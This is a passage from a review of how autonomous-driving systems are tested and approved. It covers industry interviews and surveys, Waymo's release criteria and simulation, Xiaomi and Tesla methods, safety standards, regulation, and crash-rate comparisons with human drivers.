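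Several of the experts interviewed in 2022 said they could not yet approve a car on simulation alone. One knew of no supplier that would guarantee its simulator was good enough to replace real tests. A 2017 study by Knauss and others, with 26 participants, had already identified the lack of certified simulators, so the problem had lasted at least five years. One person carried out and analysed all of the 2022 interviews, so the division into 31 challenges partly reflects that person's judgement.

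### Choosing dangerous scenarios

Song, Engström and Runeson (2023), in *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios*, focused on how companies choose the scenarios most likely to expose a danger. In 2022 they interviewed 13 people from seven companies in Sweden, four of which made vehicles.

Ten of the 13 interviewees defined a critical scenario as one that could lead to harm. Some also used the term for situations in which a sensor fails, very rare situations, or every relevant scenario. One said that engineers often don't know which scenarios a change to the system will affect, so they have to test them all. This is particularly true when the change is retraining.

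People still did most of the selection by hand. Experts could produce a useful first set quickly, but one engineer said this approach "soon hits the ceiling on the coverage". One company left critical scenarios until late in development because early versions often failed even ordinary ones.

Recorded driving was another important source of tests. For automatic emergency braking, one team collected recordings covering hundreds of thousands of kilometres. It searched them for moments that had triggered dangerous errors, such as full braking for no reason, and turned those moments into tests. But a company that changes its sensors may have to record its scenarios again. Accident records include crashes caused by drunk drivers, which are of little relevance to an automated car, and leave out the dangerous situations in which an attentive driver avoided a crash.

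Interviewees were interested in search methods, but very few described using them. They worried that a search would produce crashes that almost never happen in traffic, and that they wouldn't know what to learn from the results. One engineer said if the simulator leaves out the properties of the real sensors, the search will concentrate on the parts of the system that come after perception. Fixing the failures it finds could then introduce new problems.

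Other engineers were less worried about realism. One argued that companies should also test situations nobody has seen yet, because traffic changes. Scooters had become a new kind of road user, and aeroplanes had occasionally landed on roads.

### Companies and researchers in 2025

The survey in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had 107 questions and 100 complete responses, 59 from researchers and 41 from people in industry. Eighty people answered about modular systems and 20 about end-to-end models. Only five of those 20 worked in industry, so the survey provides very little evidence about how companies test end-to-end models.

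In the 2022 survey, 31% of respondents had worked on end-to-end models. The share was lower in 2025, but the two surveys drew on different groups, and Liao and colleagues asked people who knew both designs to choose one. The drop therefore doesn't show that end-to-end models had become less common.

People in industry more often preferred open-loop tests, while researchers more often used closed-loop ones. According to the paper, industry also focused on real-world testing (52.73%) and researchers on simulation (62.30%). Neither percentage is possible for groups of 41 and 59 people, so the size of that difference is unclear. Search methods were still more common in research institutes.

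Nobody who tested end-to-end models reported a method that required full access to the network's internals. Most (65%) used methods that examine only its inputs and outputs, half used methods that need partial information from inside it, and some used both. The people testing end-to-end models were the least satisfied with their methods, but the 20% who gave a mildly negative rating were only four people.

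In follow-up questions, respondents explained what was missing. The paper's percentages correspond to the following numbers of answers out of 73:

| Request | Industry | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| More varied rare situations | 23 | 20 |
| Simulation closer to real driving | 16 | 21 |
| More complete criteria for judging a system | 8 | 14 |
| Better defences against attacks | 3 | 16 |

Practitioners and researchers both wanted more examples of rare situations, such as a pedestrian suddenly crossing in a blizzard, but nearly all the requests for better defences came from researchers. One practitioner pointed out that a system can achieve a low collision rate by braking hard so often that other cars may run into the back of it. Another respondent said that testing a whole system doesn't show which part went wrong. Of the answers about using language models to write test scenarios, 76% included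 complaints about inaccuracies, such as violations of physics and contradictory events.

The paper also says that only 27 people took part in the follow-up, so some may have given several of the 73 answers. For both surveys, the researchers found many respondents through public email addresses on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and fewer than 6% of the people they contacted replied. Engineers who work on confidential commercial systems are therefore probably under-represented.

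### Twelve questions at Volvo Cars

The 2026 review by Song and colleagues covers only one company, but it gives a much closer view of what engineers there want from research. The paper doesn't name the company, though two of its four authors work at Volvo Cars. Four engineers proposed 12 questions about testing. Five people, only one of whom had helped to write the questions, then rated their importance and urgency from 1 to 5:

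| Question | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| How does the choice between a modular and an end-to-end design affect testing? | 4.40 |
| How can a company argue that its testing of an end-to-end system is complete? | 4.40 |
| How can it check that a simulator is credible and manage the gap with reality? | 4.20 |
| How can it adapt conventional methods, such as testing each part separately, to end-to-end systems? | 4.00 |
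| How can it reuse safety evidence across rapid retraining and over-the-air updates? | 3.80 |
| How can it test the quality of its data? | 3.60 |
| How can it argue that its testing of any automated driving system is complete? | 3.40 |
| How should it define scenario-based testing systematically? | 3.40 |
| How can it deal with an infinite number of possible scenarios? | 3.20 |
| Which measures of coverage can it use? | 3.20 |
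| How can it cover enough of the operational design domain and the long tail? | 2.80 |
| Which coverage figures define "enough testing" for closed-loop driving among other road users? | 2.80 |

All three questions about end-to-end systems scored at least 4.00. In 2022, none of the ten developers interviewed by Lou and colleagues had worked on such systems. Some said that industry preferred modular ones because end-to-end models could not handle complicated traffic.

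The mean scores are given to two decimal places, but only five people voted, so the exact order of the questions is less certain than it looks. If one person changes a score by one point, the mean moves by 0.2, which is how far the question about simulators was behind the leaders. Wording may also have affected the scores, since the raters gave 4.40 to the question about arguing that end-to-end testing is complete, but only 2.80 to the closely related question of which figures define enough testing.

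The researchers searched four databases for work on the two top-rated questions. Their first search used terms close to the engineers' own wording and found few relevant papers, so they broadened it. They chose 17 of 1,389 papers. Sixteen were about generating critical scenarios, and one was about whether testing is complete. The engineers had asked how testing an end-to-end system should differ from testing a modular one. The 16 papers may help a company test an end-to-end system, but they were not mainly about that difference.

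The search included only papers that explicitly dealt with end-to-end systems, so it would have missed much of the statistical work on rare failures and reused mileage, which applies to any design. Finding only one paper on completeness therefore doesn't mean that researchers have neglected the subject for automated cars in general.

### Which methods the engineers wanted

The researchers then presented the 17 methods to 21 practitioners in a workshop. They summarized the reactions to each method but did not publish a vote, so it is unclear how many people shared each opinion.

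The practitioners were most enthusiastic about methods that matched problems they already had. One method places patterns on a pedestrian's clothing to cause errors in the driving network. The practitioners considered it highly relevant because they had seen clothing colours make their own system miss part or all of a pedestrian. They were much less convinced by UniAda, which changes pixels throughout a video to disturb steering and acceleration, because they doubted that a real camera would ever record such changes.

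They also valued CCTest, which calculates the hardest cases a car should still be able to handle. In their experience, differences in performance show up most clearly near the limits of safety. They liked EpiTESTER as a way to manage a growing database of scenarios. They thought CoCoMagic, which looks for differences between two versions, could support their regression testing, though the paper describes this as initial feedback.

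The practitioners also often approved of methods that made traffic realistic. They liked OSG because it learns from real driving how natural a scenario is. They were interested in MARL-OT, which trains several surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations together. It suited their move from fixed traffic to traffic that reacts to the car. They saw some use for a simulated pedestrian trained to cause collisions, but had not tried one. CADiffusion, which edits lane markings in road images, interested them because it could show how an error that affects only the camera changes the planned path.

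The engineers had doubts about two methods, MORLOT and MOEQT, that use reinforcement learning to make a car break stated requirements. They found the scenarios from MORLOT hard to interpret and thought that pursuing violations such as speeding could produce unrealistic tests. They raised similar concerns about MOEQT. They considered STCLocker, which looks for situations in which several automated cars block one another, a lower priority than methods that find collisions.

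Some methods seemed useful but too hard to adopt. AutoFuzz has to create and alter scenarios freely, but many of the company's scenarios were logs of recorded drives that engineers could not fully search or modify. For example, if a pedestrian in a log steps out 14 metres ahead, AutoFuzz must be able to move her to 13 or 15 metres. SafeMVDrive and another method that generates camera images were difficult to adopt because they chain together several models and tools, which the company would have to connect to its existing systems and maintain.

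The practitioners also asked for a common framework for comparing methods. Without one, a company would have to build each tool into its own systems to find out which worked best.

The Volvo review and the earlier Swedish interviews share a first author and possibly some participants, so their agreement about realism is not fully independent. In both, engineers judged methods that most of them had not used. Their doubts about cost and compatibility are probably reliable, since they know their own tools, but they would have to try a method to learn whether it finds important failures in their cars.

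### What counts as enough testing

One expert told Beringhoff and colleagues in 2022 that engineers needed to define formally when they had tested enough. Some companies had set a distance for road tests. A developer interviewed by Lou and colleagues said that road testing required 50,000 to 100,000 kilometres, spread over highways, country roads and city streets.

Such a rule is easy to apply, but it provides little evidence about crashes. At human drivers' rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, a car has about an 89% chance of completing 100,000 kilometres without a reported crash. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have about a 31% chance.

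Engineers who count scenarios instead of kilometres also need a way to convert between the two, which one of the German experts considered the biggest problem in testing. Suppose a car passes 10,000 scenarios drawn at random from one kind of traffic situation. With 95% confidence, its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 scenarios. If a car meets this kind of situation once every 10 miles, that limit equals 3,000 failures per 100 million miles. If it meets one every 1,000 miles, the limit is only 30. The same test result can therefore give a limit far above or far below the human crash rate, depending on how often the situation occurs, which the test didn't measure. Beringhoff and colleagues found no publication that addressed the conversion.

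Many engineers hope to use coverage, the share of possible situations that their tests include. The Volvo review has only one paper on completeness. It describes SAFR-AV, which finds recordings of a manoeuvre such as a lane change, learns which speeds, distances and other values occur together, and then generates plausible variations. The practitioners considered this highly relevant because they already used real driving data to increase coverage.

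Coverage, the share of possible combinations of conditions that have been tested, depends on how finely engineers divide up those conditions. If they divide a pedestrian's speed, her distance from the car and the brightness of the light into three ranges each, there are 27 combinations, and 27 tests can cover them all. With ten ranges each, there are 1,000 combinations, and the same 27 tests cover 2.7%. Neither figure shows whether a car that passed one test in a combination would pass another in the same combination.

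Song and colleagues list four open questions about test coverage: what target to set, how much is achievable, how to measure it, and how it relates to completeness and safety. Retraining makes the last question harder to answer, because a company can run the same tests on a new network and get the same coverage figure even if the network has become worse in situations that fall between the tested ones.

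Some of the engineers interviewed in Sweden thought companies should stop trying to find every dangerous scenario. They proposed setting an acceptable level of remaining risk, as the aerospace industry does, and designing cars to cope with untested situations. One gave the example of a Tesla that could not classify a horse-drawn carriage. A car doesn't need to identify the object if it slows down or pulls over, but engineers would still have to test whether it does so reliably.

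## What developers publish and what rules require

Engineers at Volvo Cars asked how a company can argue that it has tested an end-to-end system completely. Companies that run driverless taxis face a similar question with each software release. Waymo has published the most about how it answers that question, and nearly everything below about its procedure comes from the company itself.

### Twelve criteria for a release

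In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) list twelve criteria that their employer, Waymo, applies to each release candidate. A candidate is one combination of software, hardware, vehicle and service. Reviewers judge each candidate for particular cities, driving conditions and fleet sizes.

| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and reduced those above a set level of risk |
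| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and with what result |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a measurable check for every written requirement |
| Collision avoidance | Results in conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model of a human driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with a human rate |
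| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars, compared with target rates |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and performance in traffic, compared with targets |
| Vulnerable road users | Notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Coverage of situations that could cause serious injury, and performance in them |
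| Conservative severity | Each software bug, rated by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Risks still above "very low", and whether teams resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, with the power to suspend the service |

Several of these criteria measure how thoroughly the company did its work, so a candidate could do well on them without driving well. The driving criteria rely on tests of the candidate and on data from older versions, where Waymo considers that data still relevant. The statistical methods for reusing old mileage show how much depends on that judgement, but Favarò and colleagues give no rule for deciding which data is relevant.

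For the high-severity criterion, reviewers try to measure the long tail by considering how often Waymo is still discovering new kinds of dangerous situation. A standard way to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is to divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If testers have recorded 2,000 dangerous events and 40 kinds have appeared only once, the chance is about 2%. Waymo does not say it uses this method, which is reliable only if the events are a fair sample of what the cars will meet and somebody recognised them as dangerous.

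Waymo doesn't use a formula to combine the twelve results. The person responsible for each method writes a report, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. No criterion automatically overrules the others, although single events have blocked releases. The team that writes the overall safety argument is separate from the people who run the tests, but both work for Waymo.

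The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude dense fog, limit the fleet's total mileage, give some cities fewer miles than others, and send the new version to a few cars first. Such a gradual release limits the harm from a bad version but reveals only fairly common faults. Suppose the fleet drives 5 million miles a week and 5% of those miles are on the new version. After a week without a crash, the developers can claim with 95% confidence only that the crash rate is below

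$$\frac{3}{250{,}000} = 1{,}200 \text{ per 100 million miles}$$

That is about six times the rate of reported crashes for human drivers.

### Staged conflicts and a model of a careful driver

For the collision avoidance criterion, Waymo's crews stage conflicts on a closed track. Waymo (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian who breaks away from a group outside a restaurant and steps into the car's path. The crew records the event, and engineers reproduce it in simulation. They then change the positions or speeds of the other road users until the car would probably need to act urgently to avoid a collision. They can do the same with hazards the cars met during road tests.

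Waymo compares the car's response with that of a model called NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Waymo (2022) explains that the model's reaction time is measured from when the situation becomes surprising. It is shorter when the surprise is sudden, as when the car in front brakes hard, than when the danger develops slowly.

The result can depend heavily on this timing. In the earlier braking example, a pedestrian stepped out 14 metres ahead of the car, which started braking after 0.6 seconds and hit her at 2 metres per second. A model driver who started braking after 0.5 seconds would have stopped in time, so the car did worse than the benchmark. One who took 0.7 seconds would have hit her at 4 metres per second, so the car did better.

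Waymo scores scenarios in groups, and each group has a minimum score. A scenario counts for the car if the car did better than the model, and against it if the car did worse. If the score were a simple sum, a car that did better in 15 of a group's 100 scenarios and worse in 5 would score +10. It would pass if the minimum were +10 or lower, even if all five worse results involved pedestrians emerging from behind vans.

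Waymo (2026) has since introduced ReD, a fuller model developed with the Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly determines when a person would react. ReD also estimates what other road users intend, updates that estimate as the situation changes, and selects braking, swerving or both. It can represent a driver who slows before anything goes wrong, for example when passing a parked van. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can study the benchmark even though they cannot run the company's own tests.

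*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared Waymo's system with NIEON in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes. In 16 conflicts that another road user started, Waymo's system removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84%, so less than half as much risk remained with Waymo's system. Waymo's system also had the lower risk in every conflict. If the simulation is accurate, this is good evidence that the system can respond well to mistakes by others. However, 16 conflicts are a small sample, and by design they exclude dangers that the car itself creates.

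### One base model for driver, simulator and critic

Waymo does much of its testing in simulation. Waymo (2026) describes a world model built on Genie 3, a general video-generating model from Google DeepMind. It produces matching camera and lidar data, and engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. The example scenes include a tornado and an elephant on the road. The announcement doesn't report how often the car makes the same decision in a generated scene as in the real one, which is the figure a tester would most need.

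Waymo first trains large "teacher" models, which are too slow to run in a car, then trains the smaller "student" models that its cars use to reproduce the teachers' behaviour. It does the same for the simulator and for the Critic, the network that flags poor driving. A good result for a teacher therefore does not show how well its student will drive, and large-scale tests also depend on a simplified version of the simulator.

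Waymo adapts its driver, simulator and Critic from the same foundation model, though it says that without a discerning Critic, the driving system risks "grading its own homework." If the foundation model has never learned to recognise some kind of obstacle, the car may hit it, the simulator may not generate it and the Critic may not flag the collision. Training the three differently for their separate tasks should reduce this problem, but Waymo has not published a measurement of how often they make the same mistake.

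Waymo describes the onboard layer that checks each proposed path as AI-based, although it checks paths against fixed physical limits and traffic laws. Zhao and colleagues suggested basing strong prior confidence on simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Waymo's layer may well prevent crashes, but engineers cannot verify all of it that way.

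### Xiaomi's closed-loop training

Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker, has published more about how it tests its simulator. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (Xiaomi Auto World Model Team, 2026) describes a world model that generates video for up to seven cameras at once. The team used it to retrain a driving network and to compare versions of one.

For retraining, they took an end-to-end model and let it drive in the generated scenes. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they earn more reward than expected. The car earned rewards for making progress and staying on the drivable surface. It lost points for collisions, leaving the road, uncomfortable driving and getting too close to a collision. The last of these penalties depended on the shortest time to collision, $t$, in seconds:

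$$r = -\max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{3-t}{1.5}\right)\right)$$

A car that stays at least three seconds from a collision loses nothing. At two seconds it loses 0.67 points, and at 1.5 seconds or less it loses the full point. Unlike imitation learning, this method needs no recording of a human handling the situation correctly.

The team then compared the retrained model with two existing ones in 1,000 test scenes from NAVSIM:

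| Model | Collision rate | Scenes completed | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 1.4% | 80.3% | 81.0% |
| ST-JEPA | 1.2% | 95.2% | 84.7% |
| Retrained in the world model | 0.4% | 96.3% | 84.5% |

The collision rate fell by two-thirds compared with ST-JEPA, from 12 scenes to 4, with almost no loss of progress. The strength of this evidence depends on how many scenes the two sets share, which the team did not report. If the retrained model's four collisions were all among ST-JEPA's twelve, it fixed eight scenes and broke none, which would happen by chance only about 0.8% of the time. If there was no overlap, it fixed twelve and broke four, and chance would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time.

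The team also retrained the model in the simulator it used for the test, although on different scenes, so some of the improvement may come from adapting to that simulator. The collision penalty in training applied to any contact, whoever caused it. In one of the team's examples, ST-JEPA's car waited behind a stopped vehicle until another car hit it from behind, though a real driver following it might have stopped.

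The other experiment is more directly useful to a developer who retrains often. The team ran six versions of one driving model in the simulator and compared the results with those from tests in real vehicles. For dangerous lane changes and late braking, the versions ranked in the same order in both. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because a higher score in one test meant fewer errors in the other.

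Most published comparisons of simulators rank different designs, so a comparison of versions is welcome. But with only six versions, the 95% intervals for the strength of the two correlations are wide, running from about 0.2 to 0.99 and from about 0.1 to 0.98. The team presents the two behaviours as examples and does not give the results for each version, so it is unclear whether the simulator would also have ranked the versions correctly on other behaviours, such as braking for pedestrians.

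### From a trigger on the car to the next release

Developers with large fleets can collect real failures as well as generating them. Tesla has described the most extensive system for doing so, mainly in talks by its engineers. Applied to the pedestrian behind the van, the process works roughly like this:

1. Engineers send a trigger to the cars, which is a small program that saves a recording when some condition is met. It might look for hard braking by the driver when the network planned to continue, or for a pedestrian who appears in one frame and vanishes in the next.
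2. The car saves the seconds before and after the event and uploads them.
3. Engineers search the stored recordings for similar cases, or write a new trigger to collect more of them.
4. People and software label the clips. Software can use later frames to label earlier ones. Once the pedestrian is in full view, it can work backwards to where she was when the van hid most of her.
5. Developers retrain the network on the new clips together with ordinary driving.
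6. They test the new version on clips left out of training, on older failures and in simulation.
7. They release it to a small group, watch for problems and then send it to more cars.

In a 2021 conference talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said that the company had used 221 triggers to collect a million ten-second clips, or about 2,800 hours of driving, for a new perception network. In each of seven rounds, Tesla ran the network in customers' cars in "shadow mode", in which the network processes live images but does not control the car, and collected examples of its mistakes.

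Shadow mode provides far more varied data than a test fleet could, but it is an open-loop test. The new network doesn't control the car, so it never has to recover from its own errors. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps back, and the driver doesn't notice her either, the event may not trigger a recording. Waymo's Critic can review driving without waiting for somebody to intervene, but this works only if the Critic detects the problem.

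Tesla has usually given new versions of its driver-assistance software to employees first, then to a limited group of customers, then more widely. These drivers must supervise the car, both protecting other people from its mistakes and providing Tesla with new examples of failures. In 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, described a simulator that generates video for all the car's cameras in response to the network's actions. He said Tesla can use it to replay old failures with a new network, create dangerous variations and train by reinforcement learning. Tesla has illustrated these claims with demonstration videos but has not published a comparison of simulated and real results like Xiaomi's.

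### What the standards ask for

Four standards bear most directly on this work. Companies can choose whether to follow them unless a law or a contract says otherwise.

ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a detector works as designed but misses a pedestrian in low sun. To follow it, developers must look for conditions that could trigger such failures, decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and gather evidence that they have met that limit. One of its main aims is to reduce the number of dangerous situations that nobody has yet identified.

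ISO 34502 describes how to use scenarios to test automated driving on motorways. Developers systematically test conditions that can disturb perception, such as glare, the actions of other traffic, and disturbances to the vehicle itself, such as a slippery road. The car should avoid collisions that are both reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Developers can judge what is preventable by what a competent and careful human driver could avoid, much as Waymo does in its tests.

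ISO/PAS 8800 covers machine learning itself. It requires developers to state what the network must do, show that the training and test data suit that purpose, and explain how their tests support the claim that the network is safe enough. In the van example, an assessor could ask how many partly hidden pedestrians the data contain and whether near-copies of the training images have ended up in the test set.

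UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the system is safe for a particular use. The standard lists many topics that the argument must address. Developers must also choose measurements that would show after release if part of the argument was wrong. For example, if the argument assumes that the car misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million, someone must keep checking that figure.

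| Standard | What it mainly examines | What it means for a retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | The developer's process, with test results as evidence | Check whether the change creates new hazards and repeat the affected work |
| ISO 34502 | How the driving system behaves in scenarios | The developer decides which scenarios to repeat |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The network, its data and the process that produced them | Review the data, the tests and the safety argument again |
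| UL 4600 | The developer's safety case | Revise every part of the argument that the change affects and reassess it |

None of the four standards sets a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles. That is defensible, because a delivery robot and a motorway lorry need different limits, but it means two companies can follow the same standard and accept very different risks. How much work a developer repeats after retraining depends largely on how it decides which work the change has affected. Since retraining can change a network's behaviour in any situation, a cautious developer would have to repeat nearly everything.

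### Approval before sale and action afterwards

In Europe, a carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a new model. A national authority grants it after examining the design and sample vehicles, usually with help from a technical testing company. For automated driving, the authority also audits how the manufacturer manages safety.

The global rules that the United Nations forum approved in June 2026 require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a review of its safety case, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring after release. These checks cover the developer's process and the whole vehicle, but do not test the network separately. One version of the rules is a regulation for countries that recognise each other's type approvals, and it should take effect in early 2027 under the usual timetable. The other is for countries outside that arrangement, including the United States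 and China, which have to write it into their own law before it is binding.

An older United Nations rule, Regulation 156, governs software updates. The manufacturer must have an approved system for managing updates and must record which software each vehicle runs. Before each update, it must determine whether the change affects anything the authority approved and, if so, go back to the authority. This is fairly simple to determine for a brake software update that lengthens the stopping distance. With a retrained driving network, the manufacturer may not know which behaviour has changed until it has tested the new version, so the authority relies heavily on the manufacturer's own regression tests.

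China also approves vehicles before sale. Manufacturers must report software updates to the industry ministry, and they need its approval before updating functions that drive without constant human supervision. The ministry can therefore stop a retrained version before it reaches customers. It cannot realistically repeat all the developer's tests, so it too must rely on the evidence the company submits.

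In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves the vehicles first. The standards cover things like brakes, lights and airbags but don't include a driving test for the software. A company can therefore retrain a network and send it to every car without federal permission. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, can investigate afterwards, and a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it and recall the vehicles.

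According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a police officer's hand signal in May 2026, but when passing traffic hid the officer, the car moved off and hit another vehicle. Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September and finished in early November. The recall of 4,488 vehicles became public only after that. A second recall, filed the same day, concerned cars that had entered closed motorway lanes. Waymo had no finished software fix for that problem, so it stopped motorway trips.

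American states can add their own conditions, and California requires permits for driverless cars. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the state restricted Waymo's motorway service in May after incidents involving construction zones. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed the service from late July, but its cars continued to enter active construction zones. On 11 November the state banned Waymo's driverless cars from motorways until the company can show that they respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The regulator is judging how the cars drive and has left Waymo to decide how to fix them. It has not published how many simulated or supervised trips would be enough.

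### What remains private

Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to decide when a system is ready, and says it published its approach partly to help create one. Favarò and colleagues deliberately leave out the numerical targets, arguing that companies and regulators should agree on what to measure before they agree on minimum values. That order is reasonable for writing a standard, but until they agree on those values, an outsider can know that a release met Waymo's targets without knowing whether the targets were demanding.

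Developers also don't publish failure rates in simulation. Waymo says its Critic examines tens of billions of simulated miles, but the distance means little without the number of failures and the mix of scenarios. A billion miles on empty roads might reveal fewer failures than a thousand well-chosen encounters with pedestrians. Developers have an understandable reason to keep these figures private, since a company that searches harder for failures will find more of them and may look worse than a careless competitor.

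Companies generally publish totals for the whole fleet, but the results most relevant to retraining are those for each software version. Suppose an old version had 2 serious crashes in 60 million miles and its replacement had 8 in 40 million. The fleet total of 10 in 100 million miles would not show that the replacement had six times as many serious crashes per mile. The crash reports that NHTSA collects include a field for the software version, but companies can ask the agency to keep it confidential.

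## Crash and violation records from cars in service

Companies keep most of their test results private, but in the United States they must report many of their cars' crashes. Researchers compare those reports with the crash records of human drivers to judge how safe the cars are in traffic.

### Who records what

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report a crash on a public road if its automated driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This includes crashes in which the system handed control back just before impact, and crashes between other vehicles that the company's car contributed to without touching them.

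The company has five days to report a crash if somebody died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed towing. It reports lesser crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Before June 2025, companies also had to report much smaller bumps, so a drop in reports after that date may only reflect the new rule.

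NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't require a company to report that its car stopped half a metre short of a pedestrian or ran a red light at an empty junction. *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA's notice about renewing the order, calls the order an early-warning mechanism for safety defects and rejects a proposal to add near misses because they would increase the reporting burden. Companies also don't have to report their mileage, and they can ask NHTSA to keep the written description of a crash confidential.

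Other records fill some of the gaps:

| Record | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crash reports | Crashes with the system engaged | Near misses, violations without a crash, mileage |
| California crash reports | Crashes during testing since 2014, however slight the damage | Other states, and a human record with the same threshold |
| Company mileage | Distance driven, sometimes by city | Companies that choose not to publish it |
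| Insurance claims | Injuries and damage that lead to a claim | Crashes that people settle privately or ignore |
| Police records | Crashes and violations that reach the police | About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes |
| School-bus cameras | Cars that pass a stopped bus | Everything away from buses with cameras |

The cameras are unusual because they record violations whether or not anybody gets hurt, and they caught Waymo cars passing stopped school buses.

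### Waymo's crash rates

The most recent peer-reviewed study that Waymo lists is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. It compares Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas, calculated from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage. Waymo had significantly lower rates of crashes with any injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% interval: 87% to 99%).

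The researchers counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that covers 100 miles and then hits somebody else's car has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash per 200 miles.

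Waymo's newest figures, which the company publishes itself, use the same method and run to 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

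The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for chance in Waymo's crash counts but not for uncertainty in the human rates. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when a robotaxi stops abruptly and the two cars behind it collide with each other, because police data don't count vehicles that made no contact.

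*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent study of the federal reports. It is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The researchers reduced 1,692 records from 2021 to 2024 to 977 separate incidents, then to 736 real crashes on public roads with the automation in use. They read each description and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of these crashes to the police, even counting the doubtful cases.

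Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%. The judgements are subjective, but only large errors in them would erase a difference of that size.

Waymo cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo cars from behind 40% less often, but the uncertainty interval for that figure includes no difference. Rear-end crashes also show one of the smallest improvements in Waymo's own data, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. The reason may simply be that a car has little control over the driver behind it, but unnecessary braking would also lead to more of these crashes.

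### Roads, benchmarks and deaths

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo replies that its human benchmark also excludes motorways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. That is a good answer for the streets in the comparison, although Waymo can't yet adjust for the time of day. The figures don't cover snow or motorway driving.

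The weighting matters a great deal in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, based on a human rate of 6.71 per million miles. The human rate in the IIHS study is 1.27. Some of the gap arises because Waymo allows for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report:

$$\frac{1.27}{1 - 0.32} \approx 1.87$$

The same correction raises the IIHS figure for Phoenix from 1.33 to 1.96, nearly the same as Waymo's benchmark of 1.95. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times the corrected IIHS figure. Waymo's rate of 0.67 there would be 64% below a human rate of 1.87, compared with 90% below its own benchmark. Most of the remaining difference is probably geographic, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area and Waymo's is weighted towards busy city streets. Waymo's approach seems fairer in principle, since dense streets have more crashes, but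 the size of the improvement depends heavily on how well the weighting works.

People also disagree about which human drivers to include in the comparison. The average human record includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Streetsblog USA (2026) called this standard far too low. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare the cars with either average drivers or sober, attentive ones, but add that a lower crash rate than human drivers have doesn't make a service "safe".

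In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars. The second comparison is somewhat stricter because newer cars have better safety equipment, but their drivers can still be drunk or distracted.

Professional drivers would be another useful benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used company and state records to compare automated cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. It found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers. Waymo says no public source gives crashes and mileage for ride-hail drivers across the full range of outcomes.

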